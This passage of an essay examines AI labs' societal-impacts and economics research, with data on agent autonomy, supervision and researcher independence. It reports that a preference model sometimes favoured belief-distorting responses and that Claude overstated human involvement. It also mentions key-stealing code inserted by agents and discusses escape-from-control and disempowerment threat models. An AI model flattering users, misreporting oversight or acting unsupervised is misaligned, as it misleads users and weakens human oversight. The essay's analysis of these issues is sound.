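Removing spammers is an easy test, because Anthropic would want to do that anyway. A finding that Anthropic might be reluctant to act on would be a better test, and Sharma and colleagues reported one. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which responses people will like. They found that even a preference model meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favored the response with more potential for such distortion. If Anthropic trained Claude to avoid these responses, some users might like it less.

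McCrory's economists are working on another change that could be expensive. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, McCrory said they were exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology toward augmenting workers instead of replacing them. The idea comes from the theory of directed technical change, which holds that inventors can choose to develop tools that make workers more useful rather than tools that replace them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," McCrory said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). McCrory also wants to show Anthropic where its decisions trade public benefit against commercial interests.

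It isn't even clear what would count as success. Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who moderated the forum, asked how McCrory would classify a model that replaced Furman's research assistant. McCrory answered that it would augment Furman and displace the assistant. The assistant would not appear in Anthropic's usage data, so the company could raise the share of augmentation in that data without protecting anyone's job.

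Anthropic could settle much of this question by publishing a list of its researchers' recommendations, including the ones it rejected, with measurements from before and after each change. The most convincing example would be a change that Anthropic kept because harmful conversations became rarer, even though approval ratings or revenue fell. If the list consisted mainly of spam removal and reports that were ignored, it would be hard to keep describing the research as a way to make models safer.

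### Which risks matter most, and how soon

A team could be working on the wrong problem even if the company always follows its advice. Someone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years will put alignment first, even while accepting everything Kulveit and colleagues say about the longer run. The case for studying disruption is stronger if that escape is unlikely or far off.

Economists don't agree on the timing either. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that in July more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, among them Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, signed a public letter asking policymakers to make the study of AI's economic effects a priority. They called the coming transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". But the Industrial Revolution was not a catastrophe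 in this sense, and another huge disruption need not be one. Anthropic doesn't say which of its three scenarios is most likely.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the Societal Impacts team and colleagues, measures how much freedom people give AI agents and how closely they supervise them. This kind of social measurement is relevant to the fear of losing control of AI, because an agent can do much more damage if nobody is watching it.

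The researchers used two sources because each was limited. Claude Code data covered whole sessions, but only for one product, which people use mostly for programming. API data covered thousands of business customers, but the researchers could study only single actions, such as running a piece of code or sending an email. They sampled 998,481 of these actions and had Claude rate each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

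In Claude Code, Claude typically worked for about 45 seconds after a user's instruction before stopping. The longest stretches of work grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so better models probably don't explain all of it. The researchers think users were also coming to trust Claude more and giving it harder tasks.

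Newer users let Claude act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. The researchers interpret this to mean that as people gain experience, they move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

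That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments. Experienced users may interrupt more often only because they attempt harder work. Claude also paused for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Pausing at the right times makes a model safer, but this safeguard depends on the model reporting its uncertainty honestly, which is a matter for alignment research.

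In the API data, a human seemed to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where supervision presumably matters most. Claude also tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. One of the riskiest groups of actions, inserting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The researchers believe that many such cases were security tests, but they had no way to check. Looking at actions one at a time would also miss an agent that did harm through a series of innocent-looking steps.

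Anthropic concluded that governments shouldn't require a human to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells these agents and would benefit if there were no such rule. The data show that experienced users abandon step-by-step approval when they have the choice, but not that agents are safer without it. To test that, researchers would need to plant errors in agents' work and compare how many errors people catch with and without step-by-step approval.

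Reviews of real incidents would help show which risks deserve priority. For each serious failure, investigators could ask whether the model pursued a goal nobody gave it, or followed instructions while people failed to check the results. If most failures involved unintended goals and grew worse as models improved, that would strengthen the case for putting alignment first. Failures of supervision would give social scientists more to do.

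Slow disempowerment needs different evidence, because the economy could boom while people lost control of it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital. Their argument also implies that firms with strict human oversight will lose out to firms without it, which economists could test sooner. If the two kinds of firm did equally well, perhaps because customers or insurers insisted on oversight, Kapoor and colleagues would have better grounds for trusting institutions to keep up. AI companies could supply only part of the data for this test, because they can't see whether a person later reviews the output of an agent that appears to work alone.

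## Whether the research can be candid inside a company

The companies that sell AI hold much of the evidence on how it affects work and society. Researchers who want that evidence usually have to join one of these companies or accept its terms, and either way the company gets some say over what they publish.

### The case for working inside

The main attraction of doing this research inside a company is the data. In its May agenda for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic (2026) argued that research on AI's effects on the economy and society needs close contact with the most advanced systems, just as safety research does. An economist at a university can survey workers or analyze public statistics, but can't sort a million recent conversations with Claude by topic.

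Ganguli also offers recruits a team to work with. Two members of the Societal Impacts team, Kunal Handa and Saffron Huang, were choosing between Anthropic and graduate school at MIT when he recruited them. Ganguli told Field, writing for The Verge, that when he asked what they wanted to accomplish in a PhD, they described what his team was already doing. At Anthropic they could do that work with engineers, designers and product managers, whereas in academia they would be "lone wolf-ing it".

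The people Ganguli was trying to hire worried mainly that a university would leave them freer to publish research that makes AI companies look bad. He replied that Anthropic had so far let his team publish such findings, including ones about problems the company needed to fix. He says that in four years he has never felt unsupported by the company's leaders. This is useful testimony, but Ganguli heads the team and was recruiting for it.

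Insiders can also speak directly to the people who build the models, though this may matter less for economists than it sounds. Clark said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in June that the economic data "doesn't feed directly back into the models", according to *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (The Transcript Desk). Anthropic does learn from the data where Claude is weak and where people use it heavily, but any software company would want to know that. Clark thinks getting the data to policymakers and journalists is more important.

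His broader defense is that technology companies used to tell only optimistic stories about their products, and that social media showed why this doesn't work. He expects that within a year or two he will be showing a policymaker a graph that has suddenly become steep in one part of the economy, and hoping for a response. Chatterji similarly wrote in July that by publishing quickly, OpenAI's team helps people act "while the window for making decisions is still open", as Tiku reported in The Washington Post. This speed is an advantage because an economics paper can take years to get through a journal.

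Clark and Chatterji both run the research they are defending. But when Clark was asked whether San Francisco's AI researchers should decide what everyone else learns about the technology, he conceded that they shouldn't decide alone and said the law should eventually require disclosure. His answer weakens the case for relying on companies' goodwill.

### The case against it

Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that an oil company would not let its staff write whatever they liked about climate change, and that AI companies are no different. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish.

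Carson chairs a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and Anthropic is one of its backers. His criticism might be more credible because it could embarrass a donor, but he declined to name the companies, so readers can't tell whether he was criticizing Anthropic or its competitors.

Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks the companies influence people they haven't hired. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most of the people on that floor had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. A doctoral student who hopes for such a job may avoid a question that would annoy the company, without any employer having to censor anything. Casper has taken a side, having said publicly in May that he would never work for a big technology company. His account of his colleagues is an impression, but it could be tested by comparing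 what young researchers study before and after the labs start hiring in their field.

Molly Kinder worries more about whether AI companies' employees can speak freely than about the companies' data. A former Brookings Institution researcher, she now runs a new organization on AI's effects on workers, so she both competes with the company teams and depends on what they release. She expects the professors who joined Anthropic and Google this year to push for more data. But few experts both know the technology well and have the public's trust, and she thinks the public will lose something if they can't speak freely.

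### Two departures from OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's Economic Research team, left in September 2025. That December, WIRED reported that he had warned colleagues in a parting message that the team was becoming an advocacy arm for the company. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but, because it was also putting AI into the world, should build solutions as well as point out problems.

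Cunningham's warning is the best evidence of pressure inside any of these teams, because he had worked on the company's largest published study of how people use ChatGPT and knew how the team operated. The anonymous accounts are harder to judge, because readers can't tell how close the sources were to the decisions or why they talked.

Kwon's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a company could follow his principle either by publishing bad news with a proposed remedy or by withholding the news until it had one. OpenAI's economists have since listed layoffs and the distribution of economic power among their subjects in *The “How” and “Why”*. They also describe themselves as "a small team within an AI lab" that can't be the only source of truth. A list of subjects is a weak answer to Cunningham, though, since he complained about what happens to the findings.

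Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, in the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained why in an essay for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, but she feared that advertising based on what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate them. People had shared these things partly because they believed ChatGPT had no hidden agenda. She expected OpenAI to follow its advertising rules at first but break them later, because the revenue would give it a strong reason to.

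This is a complaint about business strategy. Hitzig did not accuse OpenAI of blocking her research, but she wrote that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. She then went to Anthropic, so she evidently doesn't think all research inside AI companies is compromised. *Zoë Hitzig*, a faculty profile from the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy, also lists her as an incoming assistant professor. Researchers with a university post waiting can more easily be outspoken than colleagues who would lose their whole income by leaving.

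### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has released some unflattering findings, including that its own monitoring had missed networks of spam accounts. McCain told Field he was "pretty surprised" that the team could be so open, which suggests that the researchers hadn't taken permission for granted. The team's work still needs Anthropic's approval.

McCrory's finding on jobs looks like a more impressive case. In July 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's economists "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment was 4.2% in June. He found that it had not risen more among workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

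*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasted this with chief executive Dario Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

Amodei and McCrory contradict each other less than the headline suggests, because Amodei's forecast runs to 2030 and McCrory was describing the middle of 2026. Still, it is unusual for an economist to publish evidence that makes his chief executive's best-known prediction look premature.

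However, the finding also suits Anthropic. A company facing public anger about job losses benefits from evidence that workers are keeping their jobs, and Anthropic was running advertisements about fears of job losses in the same month. Amodei's warnings can suit it too, because a product that might replace half of a firm's junior office staff sounds powerful. If alarming and reassuring findings can both help the company, neither is good evidence that its researchers are independent.

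It matters more that other people can check the result. McCrory used public unemployment statistics, and Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people use Claude for, so another economist could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also publishes less welcome findings and warnings. McCrory told Odd Lots that his team's March report found somewhat weaker job-finding rates among young workers in highly exposed roles, although a 2021 hiring boom in those roles might explain it. A 2026 policy paper from Anthropic warns that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor".

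Anthropic agreed to release all these examples, which weakens them as evidence of candor, because nobody outside the company can count the drafts it didn't release. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results, so anyone can see which trials never had their results published. AI companies could register their larger studies in the same way, so that outsiders could at least see when results were missing.

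### Letting outsiders study the data

In spring 2026 Anthropic tried a different approach and let outside researchers ask their own questions. It gave three groups access to results from Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) names the groups as the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

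Each group wrote a set of questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford researchers studied how people divide work with Claude and found that in more than half of conversations, people handed over tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. The Oxford group is studying how people feel while using Claude. METR is estimating how much time coding agents save, and its early results suggest that newer models save more.

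The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, the company's confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could otherwise publish what they liked, even if it was inconvenient for Anthropic. The company asked for some corrections to the researchers' description of the method, and says it had no influence on their conclusions.

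These are good terms, but the researchers depended on Anthropic in other ways. They saw only categories and the share of conversations in each, so they couldn't check whether Claude had sorted the conversations correctly. Anthropic's own staff work under the same restriction when they use the tool for research, but they can reword a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups had to practice on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Those chats are more casual than typical use of Claude, and some questions that worked on them gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

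Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how this can happen. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even without evidence. Asked about people's attitudes to running, for example, it might decide that somebody who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. The original tests of the tool covered only the topics of conversations, not Claude's judgments about users' emotions, which the Oxford study relies on.

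Anthropic also controlled what data the groups received. It chose partners it already knew and trusted, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share. The company altered or withheld categories covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards. It also removed every result from one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. Anthropic may well have been right to remove them, though it was making that decision about a study of itself.

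The pilot's biggest gap was business use, because it left out customers on Anthropic's team and enterprise plans and its API. An outside economist looking for signs that companies are replacing staff would want that data most. Anthropic has published the exact results that the three groups received, so other researchers can at least check the analysis based on them.

OpenAI's terms leave it more room to influence what outsiders say. Each project in its Economic Research Exchange receives a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved data under a nondisclosure agreement. According to OpenAI (2026), researchers design and analyze their studies independently but coordinate publication with the company, partly to ensure "appropriate context". Researchers and the company could easily disagree about how much context a finding on layoffs needs. The first group of researchers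 includes economists from Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley, so these terms now apply to some of the outsiders who might otherwise check the company's claims.

### Working outside

Cunningham went to METR. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he works there on how to measure AI's capabilities and model recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. He left the employer he had criticized, but he also moved away from the economics of ChatGPT use. METR still needed Anthropic's permission to study Claude Code conversations. If working at METR helps people get hired by labs, the effect Casper describes could also influence evaluators.

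For people who want to stay closer to their own discipline, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risk, has a fellowship for economists and legal scholars. A fellowship like this gives researchers time and colleagues, but no access to a company's usage data. The lack of data is a serious problem for research on what people ask chatbots to do, but hardly matters for work on liability law or contract theory.

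University researchers can also get data from elsewhere. For their payroll study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen relied on task labels that Anthropic had published, but they didn't need the company's approval for their conclusions. For questions about hiring or pay, an arrangement like theirs is probably better than a job at a lab.

### Whether to work at a frontier lab at all

Some people object to these jobs even if the research is completely candid. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay urging staff who care about safety to leave the companies building the most advanced models.

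Bengio's appeal is awkward for social scientists at AI labs because their work can improve a company's reputation. Field wrote that the Societal Impacts team had contributed, perhaps more than any other, to Anthropic's reputation as the safe AI company. Anthropic has earned that credit if it is developing AI responsibly, but if it isn't, honest and careful research could make a dangerous company look more trustworthy than it is.

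Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, accepted much of this criticism but joined Anthropic anyway in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that Anthropic was not immune to the pressure to race. He still thought the work was important enough to do, and only a company that trains a leading model can decide that model's character.

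That reasoning applies better to some societal impacts jobs than to others. A researcher who tests how Claude gives advice and works with the training staff to improve it has to be at Anthropic. An economist who mainly wants to know whether AI is reducing employment could do much of that work at a university, so would have a weaker answer to Bengio.
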